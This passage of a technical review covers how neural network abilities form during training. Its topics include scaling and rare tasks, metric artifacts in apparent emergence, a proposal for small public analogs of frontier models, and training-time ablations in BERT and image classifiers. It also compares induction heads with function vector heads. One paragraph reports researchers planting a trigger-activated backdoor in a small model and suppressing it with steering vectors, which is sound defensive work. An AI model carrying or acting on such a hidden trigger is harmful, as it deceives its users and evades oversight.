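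Researchers trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, modular addition and comparing tokens in an arbitrary order. Larger models could learn the tasks from less frequent examples, and they also did better on examples they had not trained on. In a model with 20 million parameters, the weight changes caused by ordinary text often aligned with those relevant to the comparison task, either helping or disrupting it. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the two sets of changes were almost unrelated.

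This is evidence for one cause of the gap, and Huang and colleagues accept that there are others, such as limits on what a small network can represent. They did not test larger models or models trained for unusually long. Their account fits the memorisation results, where the large model memorised nearly everything the small ones had, and much more. If it is right, an ability that appears in a small model is a fairly good sign that the large one will have it too, but its absence is only weak evidence that the large one will lack it.

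### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Forecasting is hardest when an ability seems to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which scores stay close to zero as models grow, then rise rapidly. Other researchers replied that the scoring method can create the apparent jump.

The memorisation test shows how. A passage counts only if the model gets all 32 tokens right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is p³²:

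| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 32 right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 72% |

A steady improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 barely changes the final score, while one from 0.90 to 0.99 looks like a breakthrough. Consistent with this, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* found that much of what Pythia memorised was detectable token by token well before it passed the 32-token test.

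A jump is an artifact of the metric if a more gradual measure of the same ability rises steadily over the same range. BERT's loss, which reflects partial improvement, fell steeply as its grammatical attention pattern formed, so the metric did not create that jump. Lourie and colleagues report that well-chosen metrics remove some irregularities in how abilities change with size, but not all. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, or falls and then recovers.

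In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the large models' advantage on the added tasks appeared in the training loss as well as in accuracy, so it did not come from the way accuracy was scored. But they tested only five sizes, too few to show whether the change between sizes was abrupt. Averaging can also hide sudden improvements. In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite research in which the overall loss curve was smooth, and jumps in particular skills appeared only when the researchers separated the loss by type of example.

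A sudden jump in a model's score can matter in practice even when it comes from the choice of metric. A program with one wrong token in 32 may not run, so its user notices little benefit as the model gradually gets more tokens right. A metric that changes gradually is still more useful for forecasting, because it can show progress while the all-or-nothing score remains at zero.

### Small public versions of large models

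Upadhyay and colleagues propose a law that would require any laboratory releasing a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters, a similar design and the same training data. The laboratory would then train the analog to imitate the large model's outputs, a process called distillation. Outside researchers could develop safety methods on the analog for the laboratory to apply to the original.

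Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and some vectors found in small models also work in larger ones. In one experiment, researchers made a model with half a billion parameters misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then found a vector that nearly stopped the misbehaviour. They used a small extra network to translate the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it reduced the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, researchers transferred seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked as well as vectors made for that model.

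These successes cover much smaller differences in size than the proposal does. The larger models had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. One of the two studies also shares an author with the proposal. Even if a vector produces the same behaviour in two models, they may produce that behaviour by different mechanisms.

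Upadhyay and colleagues also argue that abilities grow smoothly and predictably with size. The results on rare tasks are evidence against this, and an analog might lack a dangerous ability that depends on rare training text. Memorisation gives a rough idea of how much could be missing: the three Pythia models with 0.5% to 5% of the largest model's parameters identified only 20% to 40% of the passages it memorised. Distillation might narrow this gap, but a model trained to imitate another's answers may arrive at them by a different process.

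The estimated cost looks too low as well. The proposal's total of about $93,000 includes 5,700 processor-hours to train an analog with 8 billion parameters from scratch. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. If each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 5,700 hours are enough for about 170 billion tokens. One of the open collections in *DataDecide* contains 2.3 trillion tokens, so an analog trained on the same data as a frontier model would cost many times more than estimated, though still little compared with the frontier model.

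Researchers could still use analogs to develop methods and find candidate mechanisms to look for in the large model. But finding nothing dangerous in an analog would be poor evidence that the large model is safe.

### Forecasting and explaining

The most successful of these forecasts do not specify a mechanism. A developer can use a ranking of small models to choose a text collection without knowing what the models learned from it. The link between loss and ability that Lourie and colleagues rely on holds even across different architectures.

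Researchers can also understand a mechanism correctly and still be unable to forecast well from it. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, could not predict when their modular addition network would grok. Some mechanisms allow testable forecasts. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking from the efficiency of two circuits, and they could test the prediction because they controlled the whole training set and could measure both circuits separately.

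The quantities that a theory needs may be too hard to measure in ordinary text. If Huang and colleagues are right that a model learns a task once it has room for features of that utility, a developer would have to know how often each task occurs in the training text and how complex it is to forecast which abilities the next model will gain. A task's frequency is hard to count because the same task can appear in many forms, and Huang and colleagues say that the complexity of a natural task is difficult even to define, so they added artificial tasks to the text at frequencies they could set.

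## Experiments that change the course of training

Ablation shows what a trained network needs. To test whether it had to form a certain structure to learn an ability, researchers train the network again and prevent that structure from forming.

Naomi Saphra gives a natural example of such an experiment in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. Some birds lay eggs with intricate individual markings, which help them tell their own eggs from those of parasites such as the cuckoo finch. When host species have spread to islands without these parasites, their eggs have lost the markings over generations. Biologists had to wait for birds to reach the islands, but neural network researchers can make the equivalent change to training themselves.

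### Altering a run or forking it

In the simplest design, researchers train two groups of networks that differ in one respect, with several seeds in each group. They may add a penalty to the loss that discourages a structure, or change the data for a while. In a forked design, they copy one checkpoint and continue training each copy separately. The copies are identical until the fork, so any difference between them at the end must come from what happened afterward.

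Ablating part of a trained network can't replace experiments that change training, partly because ablation may hurt performance only by disrupting other parts that formed around the missing one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add that ablating one neuron can make an essential property look unimportant when several neurons share it, because the others still work.

When researchers apply the penalty matters as much as what they penalise:

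| Experiment | What a lasting drop in performance would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ablate the structure in the finished network | The finished network depends on it |
| Penalise the structure throughout training | Training finds no equally good solution without it |
| Penalise it early, then stop | It has to form by a certain time |
| Penalise it only after it has formed | The network can't adapt to losing it |

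### Grammatical attention in BERT

Attention between grammatically related words in BERT rose abruptly at about 20,000 steps, just before grammatical ability did, but its strength did not correlate significantly with ability across 25 seeds. To test whether the ability depended on this pattern, Chen and colleagues trained BERT with the loss

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j),

where the sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head gives to the pair, counting both directions. A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. In one set of runs they penalised it for only the first 3,000 steps.

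The table gives averages over three seeds. BLiMP is the test of grammatical judgement, on which guessing would score 50%. GLUE is a set of language tasks on which the researchers briefly fine-tuned each model.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 | GLUE at 100,000 | GLUE at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
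| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Pattern penalised throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Pattern penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the lasting penalty, BERT scored only about half as far above chance on BLiMP as it did without the penalty. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because the standard errors at 300,000 steps are about five percentage points. But the GLUE score had almost caught up by then. Chen and colleagues conclude that some abilities depend on the pattern, though the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of them.

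Rewarding the pattern made the ability arrive earlier but made the model much worse at predicting words. A loss of 1.77 means the model typically gives the hidden word a probability of about 17%, while a loss of 2.39 means about 9%. In these runs, grammatical ability jumped before the pattern had finished rising, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the pattern only has to reach a threshold. A threshold would also explain why the 25 seeds showed no correlation. If every ordinary run passes the threshold, differences above it would have little effect on grammar, and only an intervention would keep a model below it.

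### Why a brief penalty helped and a lasting one hurt

Once the brief penalty stopped, the model developed the pattern earlier and more sharply than in ordinary training. Its good results are therefore consistent with the harm from lasting suppression, but why the delay helped still needs explaining.

Chen and colleagues think that the pattern competes with another way of predicting words. Under the lasting penalty, the loss began to fall steeply at about 6,000 steps, long before the pattern would normally have formed. The researchers measured how well the model predicted a hidden word in passages of different lengths. Predictions from long passages improved before those from shorter ones, which suggests that the model relied more on the general content of the text than on nearby words. A short penalty may give BERT time to learn some of these broader associations, which then help it form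 the grammatical pattern.

When the researchers removed the penalty around step 6,000, in the middle of the steep fall, the models did worse on every measure than when they removed it earlier or later. Removing it later did less damage, but the pattern never rose abruptly.

The brief penalty lowered the loss at 100,000 steps by only 0.02. The researchers had tried lifting the penalty at several different steps and chose 3,000 because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000, which biases the comparison in the penalty's favor. By 300,000 steps, the advantage over ordinary training was no longer significant. The two kinds of model still differed slightly more in their predictions than two ordinary runs with different seeds did, so they may have reached the same loss in somewhat different ways.

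### Neurons that favour one class

Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as pictures of a particular animal. Leavitt and Morcos measured this selectivity with

SI = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and r is its average activation for all the others. (They add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. If a neuron's average is 3 for its favourite class and 1 for the rest, it scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

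They added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded average selectivity, and trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each strength. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at one of the strongest rewards.

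The paper's title is stronger than its evidence from two other networks, in which most of the selectivity was unnecessary but not harmful. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20, but its accuracy did not improve at any setting. A third network, similar to the older VGG16, lost about one percentage point when selectivity fell tenfold.

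A network could also avoid the penalty by spreading its preference for a class over several neurons, whose combined activity would still show it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply spread the preference over several neurons. The exception was the last two layers before the output, where the most selective combinations changed little.

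### Are these neurons vestigial?

It is odd that training produces class-selective neurons if networks hardly need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an explanation in the first epochs of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last block of layers.

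The researchers suggest that all the layers at first learn a crude shortcut together. Early on, the representations in the first and last blocks were very similar, which is what one would expect if the network were close to linear and later layers mostly passed on what earlier ones had found. They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers at different times:

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
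|---|---|
| From the start and throughout | Lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 1 or any later epoch tested, and throughout | Almost none |

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from a short period when the network needed them. The evidence is mixed both on whether the network needed them early in training and on whether it later stopped needing them.

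Applying the penalty from the start did harm, which suggests that selectivity plays a role early in training. But networks that had the penalty for only the first four epochs recovered, so the early peak was useful but not essential. Networks seem to need a chance to develop selectivity at some stage, though not necessarily in the first epoch, when they usually do. The penalty was also very strong. It added 20 times the average selectivity to the loss, so an average of 0.3 added 6, nearly as much as the classification loss from guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ln 1000, or about 6.9). A randomly initialised network may train badly under such a penalty for reasons that have little to do with the neurons' usual role. Penalties a twentieth as strong made hardly any difference.

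Ablations at successive epochs give some independent support. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage early in training than later, most clearly in two of the three blocks of early and middle layers. But removing random neurons from these blocks did even more damage at every epoch, so even when the selective neurons mattered most, they mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

The late penalty shows that the finished network can learn to work with much less selectivity in these layers. The penalised network had many epochs to adjust, though, so an ordinary finished network may still use the selectivity that remains in it. "Vestigial" is plainly wrong for the last block, where removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. The term is therefore reasonable for some surplus selectivity in the early and middle layers, but not for class-selective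 neurons in general.

### Critical periods

Other interventions change the training data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) based their design on vision research, which shows that a cataract in infancy can permanently weaken a person's sight if surgeons remove it too late. To imitate a cataract, they blurred CIFAR10 photographs by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They varied how many epochs each network trained on the blurred images, then trained every network on the sharp ones for 160 more.

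If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much worse, with up to three times as many errors. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began late.

Networks recovered fully from other disturbances, namely a period of training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on noise learns nothing about images, while one trained on blurred images wrongly learns that images contain no fine detail.

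To study what was happening inside, they estimated how strongly the network's predictions depended on its weights, using a quantity called the Fisher information. Its total is the average of

‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²,

where the gradient is taken over the weights and y is an answer sampled from the network's own predictions for the image x. If small changes in the weights barely affect the predictions, the total is low. In normal training it rose quickly and then fell while accuracy kept improving slowly, and the network was most sensitive to blur when it was high. Training on blurred images shifted the strongest dependence from the middle layers to the top layer. When the researchers removed the blur early, the middle layers became important again. When they removed it late, the balance between layers stayed almost as it was.

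These results partly support using early checkpoints, because some of what forms early in training lasts. But the measure covers whole layers, and individual heads can swap roles while the general algorithm stays the same, as happened in the Pythia models.

Achille and colleagues found critical periods in several network designs, including one trained at a constant learning rate, and the damage was greater in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that critical periods occur even without the nonlinear steps, so they don't require the complexity of a modern transformer.

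It is less clear whether BERT has a critical period for grammar. In their main text, Chen and colleagues suggest that it has one, which ends with the steep fall at 6,000 steps, because the pattern no longer rises abruptly if the penalty lasts beyond that fall. In an appendix, they say instead that the model learns the suppressed behaviour as soon as they lift the penalty, which would rule out a critical period. The second statement fits only the runs in which they lifted the penalty early.

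### Forked runs and the barrier between them

A forked run can show how much of the outcome is still open at a given checkpoint. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies and finished training each with a different random order of the data. They then mixed the weights of the two finished networks, W₁ and W₂, in every proportion from all of one to all of the other, and measured

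barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)],

where E is the error rate and α runs from 0 to 1. With the loss in place of the error rate, this is the loss barrier, the term that *Model Merging* (2026) uses. If the two networks have error rates of 8% and 10% and the worst mixture has 40%, the barrier is 31 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues counted two networks as linearly connected if the barrier was below 2%.

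The deep linear network shows how a barrier can arise. With a single mode of strength 1, the loss is ½(1 − cd)². The loss is zero at c = d = 1 and also at c = d = −1. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are 0 and the loss is ½. If a run forks while the weights are near zero, small random differences can send the copies to opposite solutions. If it forks after both weights have grown clearly positive, both copies will end at positive solutions.

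Frankle and colleagues found something similar in larger networks. When they forked the runs at the very start, the mixtures did no better than guessing in all but the smallest network. The barrier disappeared if they forked later:

| Network | Point at which forked runs became linearly connected |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 16% |
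| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that fork late also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced this result. To check, the researchers trained the copies of the two CIFAR10 networks for a full-length run after the fork, and the barriers were the same.

After the early part of training, then, the order of the data no longer determines which connected region the network ends in. The lack of a barrier doesn't prove that two networks share a circuit, since the measurement uses only the error rate. A barrier doesn't prove that they work differently either, since the two solutions of the linear network have a barrier between them and compute exactly the same function. Even when both copies end in the same region, the checkpoint they came from may still be far from it.

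The region a run ends up in can matter, though. Saphra's fine-tuned text classifiers fell into separate basins, and Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that runs in different basins can also have different internal mechanisms. Researchers could fork one of these runs at many checkpoints to find out when its mechanism was settled, which they can't learn by comparing runs from different seeds.

Frankle and colleagues also used forks to study pruning. They trained a network to the end, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at step k and trained this smaller network again. A ResNet-20 that kept only 16.8% of its weights, reset to their starting values, was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. Such small subnetworks matched the full network only if k was late enough for forked copies of the subnetwork to be linearly connected. So an early checkpoint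 can contain a small network capable of learning the whole task, but the researchers needed the finished network to identify which weights belonged to it.

### Interventions on newer language models

A penalty on one attention pattern in BERT, a model from 2018, is easier to design than a penalty on a mechanism spread across a large modern model. Experimenters can instead change the training text, as in the filtering experiment that Barez and colleagues report and the rare-task experiments by Huang and colleagues. These experiments give causal evidence about which data produce an ability, but they don't identify the internal structure responsible.

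Honarvar's 2026 experiment is closer to the BERT experiment because it suppressed particular patterns of weight change while a small transformer learned an induction task. Researchers have also changed the design of transformers to test when induction heads form.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers learning algorithmic tasks often develop an interpretable partial solution while their performance seems stuck. During this plateau, their outputs also become repetitive, and their internal representations of different tokens become nearly parallel. The partial solution might help the model reach the full one or hinder it. Researchers could test this by suppressing the partial solution during training. If the sudden improvement that ends the plateau then came later or not at all, that would suggest the partial solution helps, while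 an earlier improvement would suggest it hinders.

### Needed for learning or needed for the answer

A penalty applied during training rarely changes only its target. Grammatically related words tend to be close together, so penalising BERT's grammatical attention also discouraged attention to nearby words. In the penalised models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Some of the fall in BLiMP scores may therefore come from a general loss of local context. A useful control would apply an equal penalty to attention between nearby words that are not grammatically related, and test whether BLiMP scores fall as much.

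Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause might be a structure closely associated with the one they measured. Their best reply is that when they changed when the pattern rose, grammatical ability consistently followed it. A general loss of local context would explain the bad results when they penalized the pattern, but would less easily explain why the ability came early when they rewarded it.

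Even a penalty that affected only the intended structure would not show whether the finished model still uses that structure. Penalizing class-selective neurons early in training did much more harm than penalizing them late, so a network can benefit from a structure while it learns and manage with far less of it afterwards. The BERT experiments lifted the penalty at various times but always started it at the beginning of training, so they can't show whether the grammatical heads support the finished model's judgements or only helped it acquire them.

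A penalty that began after step 20,000, once the pattern had formed, would help to separate these possibilities. If grammatical ability collapsed and never recovered, the model would seem to need the pattern. If the ability survived, the model might have already stopped using the pattern, or it might have replaced it during the extra training. To tell which, researchers would have to take an ordinary finished model and, without training it further, ablate its grammatical heads in groups so that one head couldn't compensate for the loss of another.

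## In-context learning: the most tested case

Researchers have applied nearly every method described so far to language models' ability to learn from a prompt. They have built toy models of it, followed it through checkpoints, removed the parts that seemed responsible, and retrained models so that those parts could hardly form. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in three chapters of their survey. Researchers still disagree about which mechanism large models rely on, partly because they have used the same name for two different things they measured.

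Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) call this measure the token-loss difference in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* More often, "in-context learning" means few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. For example, a model succeeds at a few-shot task if it continues "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" with "Cairo".

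### The induction circuit, step by step

Take the text A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. If the pattern repeats, the next token is C. An induction circuit predicts this with two attention heads in different layers:

1. At each position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to the current vector. The vector at C now includes the information "came after B".
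2. At the last position, where the current token is B, the induction head compares B with these records. The record at C matches.
3. The induction head copies the identity of C to the last position, which raises the score of C as the next token.

| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head | Match with "came after B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | came after A | 0 |
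| 3 | C | came after B | 1 |
| 4 | A | came after C | 0 |
| 5 | B | came after A | 0 |

A head turns these matches into shares of its attention. If its weights multiply each match by a strength β, position 3 receives

e^β / (e^β + 4),

because the other four positions each contribute e⁰ = 1. That share is 20% when β = 0, 40% when β = 1 and 97% when β = 5. Induction is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers usually give heads a score for it.

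The circuit needs two layers because one layer must write the records before the induction head in a later layer can search them. Without these records, a head could match the last B only with the earlier B, which is not the token it needs to copy.

The rule works for any tokens, so researchers test for it with random sequences repeated twice, where nothing else would help. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on such sequences, whatever circuit produces it. In GPT-2 they saw signs of a different circuit, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the previous B and the induction head attends to the next position. Two models can therefore both have induction heads by this definition but use different circuits.

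### The original evidence

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The loss curve had its only visible bump in this window, when the induction heads formed.

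Olsson and colleagues also examined how the models' predictions changed for the opening of *Harry Potter*. The models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" when it first follows "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A mechanism that copies earlier text would produce both changes.

These changes might still have had a common cause. A model that has just learned to combine heads across layers could form induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time. The researchers therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. An attention head compares the current token with a "key" for each token it can see. In the "smeared key" design, each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before:

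new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which had shown little in-context learning before, now improved sharply, and deeper models improved earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing alone, although smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that depends on the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues rated it as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

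The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, both during the early window and at the end of training. The paper had no ablations for its largest models, so its evidence for those was correlational. It also describes its case as firmer for the early window than for the end of training, because the mechanisms could later change while the token-loss difference stayed the same.

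The researchers proposed that induction heads might do more than copy by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. They gave two examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head attended to the corresponding words in a translation of the same sentence. Another, given labelled lines such as "March snake: 0", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type (a month followed by an animal). Both heads also passed the test on random sequences.

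*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) later found that large models divide copying between two kinds of induction head. Token-level heads copy individual tokens, as in the toy models, while concept-level heads copy whole words and handle tasks such as word-by-word translation. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The circuit from the two-layer models therefore also exists in larger ones, but it does only part of the copying.

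### In-context learning that fades

Toy experiments also raised doubts about whether in-context learning lasts. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled characters and then an unlabelled one. The correct label always appeared in the prompt, and each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise it.

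Singh and colleagues used two tests to tell these strategies apart. In one, they reassigned the labels at random in each prompt, so only copying would work. In the other, they left matching characters out of the prompt, so the network had to rely on memory. Accuracy on the copying test rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the memory test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, with no sign of the change in strategy. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the peak.

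Making the network deeper didn't prevent the fading. Adding more kinds of character slowed it, and so did making some kinds moderately more common than others, just as some words are more common than others. When the differences in frequency were extreme, in-context learning never appeared. Penalising large weights seemed to stop the fading. Singh and colleagues describe the fading as in a sense the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

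This experiment shows that a mechanism at an early checkpoint can disappear even though it already solves the task. It is less clear whether language models lose in-context learning this way, because the toy networks saw the same labels for millions of steps, while ordinary text keeps introducing new names and phrases that a model cannot have memorised. In-context learning also faded when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token representations from Llama models, but those networks still learned fixed labels rather than ordinary text.

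*Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* (2025), by some of the same researchers, gives a more detailed account. It found that the strategy that eventually dominates is a hybrid, in which the network uses memorised labels but chooses only among those in the prompt. This hybrid competes with in-context learning but shares some of its parts, and in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid was slowly developing alongside it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that networks can reuse induction heads for competing strategies. A head that looks like an induction head late in training may therefore do something different from what it did when it formed.

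### What an induction head needs in order to form

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* prevented memorisation by giving characters new labels in every prompt. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to label, from five possible labels. The two-layer network first stayed at about 50% accuracy because it had learned to pick one of the two labels in the prompt, but not which one was right. Then the loss dropped suddenly, induction heads formed and accuracy reached 99.99%.

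The researchers investigated the drop by "clamping" chosen activations, or holding them at set values, throughout training. They identified three smaller circuits that develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the sudden drop. One circuit copies the chosen label to the output. Earlier work had mostly studied how the network finds the right token and had treated copying as the easy part.

An induction head can seem to improve suddenly even when its parts improve smoothly, for the same reason that steady gains on single tokens look sudden on the 32-token memorisation test. If the head's effect is the product of the strengths of three parts, it reaches only about 13% of its maximum when each part is at half strength, and 73% when each is at 90%.

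The finished network had several induction heads among the eight heads in its second layer. Removing any one of them except the strongest made almost no difference. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy to about 98%, so the others could together largely replace it. Keeping only the strongest also gave about 98%. When the researchers kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, each of the eight could learn the task alone, though more slowly than the full network did.

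### Function vector heads

Function vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown in the prompt, could also explain few-shot learning. Researchers can average this output over many prompts that show a task, such as naming capital cities, and add the average to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples. The model then tends to carry out the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that induction would copy:

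induction score = average attention from the second occurrence of token i to the first occurrence of token i + 1.

For the function vector score, they took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts:

function vector score = (model's output for the right answer after the replacement) − (output before it).

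If the replacement raised the probability of "Cairo" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head would score 0.15 on that prompt. The researchers averaged the score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each. This function vector score measures how a head's output affects the answer, while the induction score measures where the head attends.

The induction heads were the top 2% of heads by induction score, and the function vector heads were the top 2% by function vector score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. Function vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores were related. In most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

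This correlation can distort an ablation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had also found. But some of those heads were also function vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with "exclusion", removing induction heads that were not among the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks.

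| Heads removed, with exclusion | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | About the same as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows with size |
| Function vector heads | A large drop, especially in larger models | Smaller than for induction heads in models above 345 million parameters |

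Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. Induction heads matter more for predicting later tokens in a long text, while function vector heads are more important for few-shot tasks. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. A researcher who generalised from that model would have greatly overestimated the importance of induction heads for few-shot tasks in larger models.

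### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

Yin and Steinhardt then examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores soon levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and kept strengthening until training ended. A checkpoint from step 10,000 would therefore have mature induction heads and hardly any function vector heads, although the finished model depends mainly on function vector heads for few-shot tasks.

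Some heads seemed to change from induction heads to function vector heads. Many of the heads that became strong function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this.

Their preferred explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. The model learns the simpler mechanism first, which helps it learn a better one that then replaces it. This would explain why induction heads appear first, why the change goes only one way, and why removing induction heads from the finished model has little effect. It would also explain why few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the same time as induction heads appear, long before there are strong function vector heads. But some function vector heads have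 low induction scores throughout training, so not all of them can have developed this way.

The alternative is that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. The added mechanism spreads a head's attention more widely, so its induction score falls even though it still performs induction. Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations count against this alternative, because removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still hurt performance a lot.

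That objection is weaker than it looks, because many of the supposedly pure function vector heads may still have performed some induction. The exclusion spared only the top 2% of induction heads, and a typical function vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Checkpoints can't show which conjecture is right, because both predict falling induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to test whether function vector heads still develop.

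### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one Yin and Steinhardt had suggested, and found that models kept learning to copy as long as copying reduced the loss. They first penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. They also reset induction heads to random weights whenever the heads formed, and a model with 160 million parameters formed about three times as many as usual.

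So they removed the incentive. Their method, called HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if the same pair of tokens, the one before it and the token itself, has already occurred in the text. In A B C A B C, the second B and the second C don't count, because AB and BC have occurred before. The second A does count, because CA is new. If U is the set of positions that count, the loss is

L = −(1/|U|) × Σ log p(token at t | earlier tokens), for all t in U.

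The model still reads the repeated tokens but is not trained to predict them. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters this way and compared it with an ordinary one. Both read 41.7 billion tokens, but HAPAX excluded 31.7% of them from the loss.

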